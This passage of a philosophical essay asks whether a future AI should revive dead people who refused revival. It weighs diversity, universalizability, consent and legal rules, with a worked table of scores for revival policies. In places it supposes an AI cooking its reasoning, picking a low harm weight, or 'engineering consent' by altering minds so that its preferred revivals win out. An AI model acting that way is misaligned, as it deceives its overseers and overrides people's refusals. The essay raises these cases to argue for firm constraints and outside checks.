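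Nebel prefers to base our reasons for preserving something on concern for its own good, which limits those reasons to beings for whom things can go well or badly. This view fits people better than statues. But it means that if the AI should revive the bookkeeper at all, it should do so for her sake, so it would again have to ask whether revival would be good for her.

### Promoting diversity and honouring it

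Even if diversity is valuable, people can respond to that value in different ways. Philip Pettit's *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) distinguishes promoting a value, which means bringing about as much of it as possible, from honouring it in one's own conduct, even when that leads to less of it overall. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but only Russell supported the Second. Someone who promotes non-violence may support a war that prevents more violence than it causes, whereas someone who honours non-violence will not fight.

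Suppose a rival AI plans to revive a thousand objectors and repair their wills, but will leave them alone if the bookkeeper's AI repairs her will. If the bookkeeper's AI promotes diversity, it would probably agree, because it would lose one unusual outlook and save a thousand. It would refuse if it instead honours diversity by never making minds more alike.

Without a rival, promoting diversity gives the AI some reason to wake a unique objector and leave her mind as it is. But the AI also has to consider how other people would react. If the bookkeeper had expected an AI to wake anyone unusual enough, whatever they had written, she might have asked for cremation. A firm promise to respect refusals could therefore preserve more minds than breaking it would. This argument is weaker in 2240 if nobody is still deciding what should happen to their brain.

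In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) argues that promoting happiness should mean making people happy rather than creating happy people, because the point is to care about people rather than a total. This is harder to argue for diversity, which belongs to the whole population and need not benefit anyone in it. But an AI can promote respect as well as diversity. In Pettit's view, acting out of respect for someone gives her respect, which is one of the act's good consequences. If the AI revived the bookkeeper to complete its collection of minds, it would not be giving her respect.

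Honouring diversity is harder to define. Unlike non-violence, diversity isn't something one person can practise alone, and Pettit doubts that agents can honour every value they can promote. The closest equivalent may be the rule against making minds more alike. This rule forbids the AI to repair the bookkeeper's will, but not to wake her unaltered, since waking her wouldn't make her more like anyone else. To rule out waking her, the AI would also have to honour her right to decide, which she would have even if she were exactly like Beth.

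## Must an agent that promotes diversity of minds treat everyone alike?

Suppose the AI values every kind of mind. It revives Owen, a retired sailor who asked for revival, and leaves the bookkeeper frozen because she refused it. This may look inconsistent, since only Owen gets a second life.

But the AI followed the same rule in both cases: revive people who would accept revival. A restaurant that brings its customers what they ordered treats them all alike, even though one gets fish and another gets soup. Bringing everyone soup would also treat them alike, but few of them would want that.

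### One rule with different results

The British philosopher R. M. Hare made the best-known argument that morality requires this kind of consistency. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) argues that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes one about a situation must be prepared to make it about every precisely similar situation, including imaginary ones in which the people have swapped places. So the AI can't hold that it should leave the bookkeeper dead just because she is the bookkeeper. It needs a reason that would apply to anyone, such as her refusal.

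Hare distinguishes universal principles from general ones. A universal principle mentions no particular individuals, while a general one is unspecific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of "Always give true evidence on oath", which is more specific than "Always tell the truth" but just as universal. In the same way, "revive everyone who would accept" is more specific than "revive everyone", but both rules apply to all the dead. The AI can therefore treat Owen and the bookkeeper differently and still be consistent, provided it would have woken her and left him if he had refused and she had asked.

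This is a modest requirement. *Freedom and reason* (Hare, 1963) calls universalizability a logical thesis from which nothing substantially moral follows, and some nasty rules satisfy it. An AI with a grudge against the bookkeeper could adopt a rule that doesn't name her but may fit only her, such as leaving dead any woman who kept accounts, was married for fifty years and donated her brain to dementia research.

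Hare detects such rules by asking whoever proposes one to imagine having it applied to them. In his example, B wants to imprison A for an unpaid debt, but B also owes money to C. If B says that creditors ought to imprison their debtors, he has to accept that C ought to imprison him. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to wake objectors for the sake of diversity has to accept that their own refusal to be woken should be overridden too.

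An enthusiast for diversity might accept this. Hare called people "fanatics" if they would sacrifice their own interests to an impersonal ideal, and in 1963 he allowed that they could escape his argument. He later argued that an ideal should count only as much as the preferences behind it, and that letting one's own ideal override other people's stronger or more widespread desires is a kind of egoism. On this view, the AI's love of variety would be one preference among many, and would not get extra weight even if the AI thought of it as a moral ideal.

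Hare's later view gives objectors little security, though, because it is a form of utilitarianism, so enough other preferences could outweigh theirs. Hare also left unsettled which preferences count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two options. One would count the pharaoh Cheops's wish for a big funeral, because the wish was about himself. The other is narrower and would count only wishes about a person's own experiences. The bookkeeper's refusal would count under the first option, and perhaps under the second, since waking up is an experience.

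According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001), Ronald Dworkin distinguished treating people as equals, with equal concern and respect, from giving them all the same treatment. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that even when two beings have the same moral status, it may not be right to treat them the same in every respect. For instance, it may be right to give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient who would benefit more from it than an older patient who matters just as much.

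A rule based only on diversity can also be universal, but it is hard to apply to people who are very similar. Suppose Ada and Beth from the previous section are both dead and alike in every respect, and the AI wants one woman of their kind. The rule "Revive one of each kind" is universal because it refers to no particular person, but it gives the AI no reason to choose Ada over Beth. The AI would have to choose at random and then tell Beth's family that she was not chosen.

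### The case for one outcome for everyone

The best reasons for treating all the dead alike come from distrust of whoever would choose among them. If an AI revives everyone it can, people will notice when someone is missing. But if it revives only those who would accept, it can explain any absence by saying that the person would have refused, and the person can't dispute this.

Hare thought that people need fairly simple principles for everyday use, partly because they easily "cook" their moral reasoning to suit themselves. Someone who lies to get out of trouble can persuade himself that the lie does a lot of good and hardly any harm. An AI that liked variety could likewise persuade itself that a dull man would have hated life in 2240 and an eccentric one would have loved it.

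Hare's "archangel" is a thinker with superhuman powers and no human weaknesses, who could work out each case from scratch. An advanced AI might come close to this, but the people who depend on it would have trouble checking whether it had. An AI that had skewed its reasoning to suit itself might be just as sure that it was an archangel.

Sorting people could also suggest that some of them matter more than others. *3. Uploading*, an online essay about the rights of uploaded people, proposes counting each original person once, so that all copies of that person share one vote and one set of rights. If we apply this to the dead, Owen and the bookkeeper have one claim each, even if an AI made a thousand copies of Owen.

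The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality describes a presumption that everyone should get an equal share of whatever a society distributes, unless a relevant difference between people justifies an unequal one. Anyone who favours unequal shares has to justify them, so an AI that revived only some of the dead would have to explain why it didn't revive the others.

The AI couldn't easily claim that it lacked the resources for everyone. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everybody should get at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. If the AI gave that much to each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, it would use only one ten-thousandth of the total.

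But a refusal seems like a relevant difference, and an equal share doesn't have to be a second life. Bostrom and Shulman think past generations should perhaps count as equal beneficiaries of a good future. They mention ways someone might benefit the dead, including carrying out their wishes, promoting their values and building replicas of them. The AI could give Owen a body and a house, and leave the bookkeeper dead, as she asked, while spending an equal share on brain research or whatever else her papers suggest she would have supported.

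Reviving nobody would also treat everyone equally, and nobody could accuse the AI of favouritism. But it would leave Owen dead without doing anything for the bookkeeper, who asked only to stay dead herself.

The worry about motivated reasoning is a good argument for simple rules, but "never wake anyone who refused" is about as simple as "wake everyone". Outsiders could check compliance by comparing the list of revived people with the forms on file. Checking what the AI does with people who left no form is much harder.

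### Four policies for a hundred people

Suppose the AI can revive a hundred people. Sixty asked for revival, ten refused it, and thirty expressed no preference. A welcome revival counts as +1, an unwelcome one as −3, and leaving someone dead as 0. We can assume all sixty volunteers would welcome revival and none of the ten objectors would.

The AI could revive all of the dead or none of them. It could also revive only those who asked (an opt-in rule) or everyone except those who refused (an opt-out rule).

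| Policy | People revived | Total if 60% of the silent would welcome revival | Total if 90% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revive all | 100 | 12 | 48 |
| Revive none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opt-in | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Opt-out | 90 | 42 | 78 |

For example, if 60 per cent of the silent would welcome revival, reviving everyone pleases 78 people (60 volunteers and 18 of the silent) but wakes 22 who mind (10 objectors and 12 of the silent). The total is 78 − (3 × 22), or 12.

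Reviving everyone scores 30 points less than the opt-out rule in both columns because it also revives the ten objectors. The choice between opt-in and opt-out depends on how many of the people who stated no preference would welcome revival. If 60 per cent would, leaving them dead is better, but if 90 per cent would, reviving them is better.

Let *b* be the benefit of a welcome revival, *c* the harm of an unwelcome one, and *p* the chance that a silent person would welcome revival. The expected value of reviving that person is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). Here *b* is 1 and *c* is 3, so the AI should revive a silent person only if *p* is greater than 0.75.

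The result depends heavily on how bad an unwelcome revival is. With the figures from the earlier proposal to revive people and ask them afterwards, the same formula gives a threshold of only one in nine. An AI that wanted to revive as many people as possible could do so by choosing a low value for *c*, so someone else should probably choose it.

The AI could also cheat by raising *p*, adjusting people's minds so that everyone was glad to wake up. Bostrom and Shulman warn about "engineered consent", and think it is better not to create minds that will probably suffer, even if they would be glad to exist. So a revival should count as +1 only if the person would welcome it without such adjustments and would have a good life.

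### Which mistake is worse with the silent dead?

The figures above make an unwelcome revival three times as bad as a missed one. The debate about organ donation offers an argument for treating the two mistakes as equal. Gill (2004) argues in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation* that taking organs from a dead person who didn't want to give them is no worse than failing to take them from someone who did. Zambrano (2021), in *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, calls this the Fewer Mistakes Argument because it supports choosing whichever policy frustrates the fewest wishes about donation.

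If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for reviving a silent person falls to a 50 per cent chance that they would welcome it. Suppose again that 60 per cent of the thirty would welcome revival. An opt-out rule revives 12 people who would mind, while an opt-in rule leaves 18 people dead who would have been glad to be revived. Opt-out makes fewer mistakes, even though it has the lower total in the table. Counting mistakes and comparing totals favour different rules whenever the chance of a welcome is between 50 and 75 per cent.

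Gill's view is more plausible for organs than for revival. The donor is dead whichever mistake the doctors make, but a person revived against their wishes is awake and may suffer. A missed revival can also be corrected later if the brain stays frozen, whereas organs can't be transplanted once the donor has been buried for years. It therefore seems reasonable to give an unwelcome revival more weight than a missed one, although three times as much is only a guess.

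An opt-out rule also needs a justification other than consent, because people who stay silent haven't consented. Den Hartogh argues in *In the best interests of the deceased* (2011) that defending opt-out donation as "presumed consent" relies on the mistaken idea that consent is a state of mind. On that idea, a silent man who would have been happy to donate has in effect already agreed. Den Hartogh finds it more promising to compare the silent donor to an emergency patient who can't answer, whom doctors should treat in the patient's own best interests.

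The comparison with an emergency doctor suits the silent dead fairly well, since the AI would likewise have to ask what would be good for each of them. But unlike the doctor, the AI can usually look for more evidence first.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for a doctor who isn't sure whether a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and order a test if it is in between.

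Suppose the AI can search a silent person's letters and ask people who knew them, and that this correctly identifies five in six of those who would welcome revival and five in six of those who would mind. If 60 per cent of the thirty would welcome it, the AI would revive 15 of the 18 who would be glad and 2 of the 12 who would mind. The first group adds 15 points and the second subtracts 6, which raises the total from the volunteers' 60 to 69. This is higher than the total under either opt-in or opt-out.

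If the search is free, the lower threshold is 37.5 per cent and the higher is about 94 per cent. A search isn't worthwhile for someone with a 30 per cent chance of welcoming revival, because even an encouraging result would leave the chance below the 75 per cent the AI needs. It isn't worthwhile for someone with a 97 per cent chance either, because a discouraging result would still leave the chance above 75 per cent.

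If the bookkeeper's refusal lapsed because of her letter, the AI could apply the same thresholds to her.

### Why a price can't protect objectors

If the bookkeeper's refusal hasn't lapsed, the AI shouldn't apply the formula to her. Otherwise it would wake her as soon as it was 76 per cent sure she would be glad, and her refusal would count only as evidence of how she would react.

Valuing diversity makes the problem worse. Suppose the AI adds a bonus of 1 point for each person it revives, whether or not the person welcomes it. If 60 per cent of the silent would welcome revival, opt-out now scores 132, opt-in 120 and reviving everyone 112. The AI still would not revive the objectors, but if the bonus rises to 4, reviving everyone scores 412 and opt-out only 402. The penalty for reviving an objector is 3 points, so any bonus greater than 3 outweighs it. We could raise the penalty to 1,000,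 but a bonus of 1,001 would outweigh that too.

Even a small bonus lowers the threshold for reviving silent people. A bonus of *d* reduces it to (*c* − *d*)/(*b* + *c*), so a bonus of 1 takes it from 75 to 50 per cent. The AI would then expose them to a greater risk of an unwelcome revival for the sake of variety. It would be fairer to ignore the bonus when deciding whether to revive someone, and to use diversity only to choose who goes first among those who qualify.

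*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes two ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to. Suppose Taney owns a cabbage patch. Under a property rule, Marshall can have a cabbage only if Taney agrees to sell it. Under a liability rule, Marshall can take the cabbage and pay what the state says it is worth, even if Taney would have asked for more. Some entitlements are also inalienable, meaning the owner can't give them up even if he wants to.

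An AI that lets a large enough benefit outweigh a refusal is using a liability rule. To protect the bookkeeper as a property rule protects Taney, it would have to leave her dead unless she had agreed to revival. If it revived nobody, even people who had asked for it, it would make the right to stay dead inalienable, and Owen could not waive it.

The usual defence of liability rules is that people sometimes can't negotiate. Calabresi and Melamed point out that the same house can have both kinds of protection, since a private buyer needs the owner's agreement but the government can take the house by eminent domain and pay compensation. The AI can't negotiate with the bookkeeper without waking her, so perhaps it should be able to take what it needs and compensate her with a good life. But governments usually take houses for projects like roads, which one owner could block by refusing to sell.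 The AI has no comparable need for the bookkeeper, and it would be compensating her with the life she refused.

In human law, a constraint can be hard to distinguish from a high penalty. Sherwin's *The Truth About Property Rules* describes property rules as placing a "prohibitively high penalty" on violating someone's rights. A high enough penalty deters almost everyone, because people have limited money and don't want to go to prison. But whether a penalty is prohibitive depends on who faces it. An AI that valued each new kind of mind at a million points could treat a thousand-point penalty as minor.

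Making the penalty infinite doesn't help either, because the AI could then never revive anyone. There is always some chance that a silent person once refused and the form got lost, or that somebody forged Owen's request, and even a tiny chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss.

A constraint avoids both problems because it isn't weighed against benefits. The AI first rules out every option in which it revives someone who it knows, after a proper search, refused. It then chooses the remaining option with the greatest benefits, and no diversity bonus can restore an option it has ruled out. A few people whose refusals have been lost may still be revived against their will. Reviving anyone who left no known preference carries this risk, which is a reason to search carefully.

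The constraint concerns what this AI does to the bookkeeper, so it applies even if someone else will ignore the refusal. Turchin suggests that if the multiverse has many branches, some will have ethics more favourable to resurrection anyway. That may be true, but it doesn't entitle this AI to ignore a refusal, just as neighbours aren't entitled to rob a house today because a burglar is certain to rob it next week.

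### Missing records and relatives who disagree

A rule can be the same for everyone and still favour people who wrote things down. A ploughman who died in 1300 couldn't opt in to a technology that nobody had thought of, so a strict opt-in rule would exclude nearly everyone who has ever lived. Under an opt-out rule, he would be revived if possible, but he never had a chance to refuse. Recent, literate people could choose whether to come back under both rules.

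As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality notes, the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't specify which differences are relevant. Being able to write seems irrelevant to whether someone should live again, but it greatly affects how much the AI can find out. Respondents in Iwasaki's survey treated silence much more like refusal than consent, but they were judging a woman of their own time who could have left instructions, so we can infer little from their answers about the ploughman.

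The records for Turchin's history simulation might begin with the first writing, around 3000 BC, or only with the twentieth century, when detailed data about many people became available. The AI would know very little about a ploughman, so it would have to guess his wishes from those of his neighbours. If the only letters from his village are the priest's, that guess would mostly reflect the priest's views on being revived.

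Even an accurate guess about a group can be wrong about many of its members. If 80 per cent of a thousand villagers would welcome revival and the AI can't tell which ones, the threshold allows it to wake them all, and 200 of them will mind. It could improve its estimate by waking a few villagers first and asking them, provided that it didn't choose only the best-documented people, who would probably include the priest and might not be typical of the village.

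Relatives may know something that isn't in the records, but giving them the decision creates other problems. Crooked Timber's *Presumed Consent in theory and practice* (2010) points out that most countries with presumed consent for organ donation let the next of kin veto it. A veto over revival would give a great deal of power to whichever relative was most opposed. If a man who never stated his wishes has ten relatives, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 65 per cent. He would be just as likely to be revived if any relative could demand it and each had the same chance of doing so.

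His relatives may also want things that have little to do with him. His mother might beg for his return, although his letters suggest he moved to another continent to get away from her. After two centuries, most of his relatives will be descendants who never met him. The AI should treat relatives as witnesses to what he wanted, and give more weight to a sister who heard him talk about death than to a great-great-grandson who would like to meet him. Someone he had named to decide for him would have a real say, but he wouldn't have been entirely silent if he had named someone.

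### When lives can't be separated

The four policies depend on the AI being able to revive one person without reviving another. It can do this with preserved brains, by repairing Owen's and leaving the bookkeeper's alone. It may not be able to do this with a history simulation, because simulating one person well means simulating the people they met. Turchin treats this as a reason to simulate everyone, but for people who refused revival, it is the main problem with the method.

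The AI could respect the bookkeeper's refusal at the last step by leaving her out of the simulated afterlife. But if the simulated people are conscious, as Turchin's concern about their suffering implies, a woman who is either the bookkeeper or very like her will already have lived for eighty-four years and died in the simulation. Turchin's mindless stand-ins would avoid this only if they could replace someone as close to another person as she was to her husband.

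Suppose one person in ten is an objector, and the AI can't simulate a volunteer well without simulating twenty other people in nearly as much detail. If objectors are scattered at random, the chance that none of the twenty is an objector is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. The AI could then simulate only about seven of the sixty volunteers in the earlier example without also simulating an objector closely.

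If the AI can't separate people at all, it can't use opt-in or opt-out and must simulate either all hundred or none. When 60 per cent of the silent would welcome revival, simulating everyone now scores higher, with a total of 12 against 0 for simulating no one. A constraint against reviving objectors would forbid it, and all sixty volunteers would have to wait for another method.

This is a lot for the volunteers to lose because other people refused. The bookkeeper's husband could complain that his wife had a right to refuse for herself but not for him. An AI that simulated her to bring him back would also have a better motive than one that wanted her for its collection, but its motive would not affect whether she was conscious. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the abuses that could happen unseen inside a computer, and suggest that digital minds may need something like the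 services that protect children. An inspector from such a service would find many people in the simulation who had asked not to be there.

The AI could instead revive the husband less accurately, by adjusting a general model of a human mind to fit his records. This wouldn't require simulating his wife, but Turchin expects it to produce only a rough model, in some ways like a very advanced chatbot. It might not be good enough to count as the husband. People who want revival could say in advance how rough a version of themselves they would accept, and whether they would rather stay dead than have their family simulated to bring them back.
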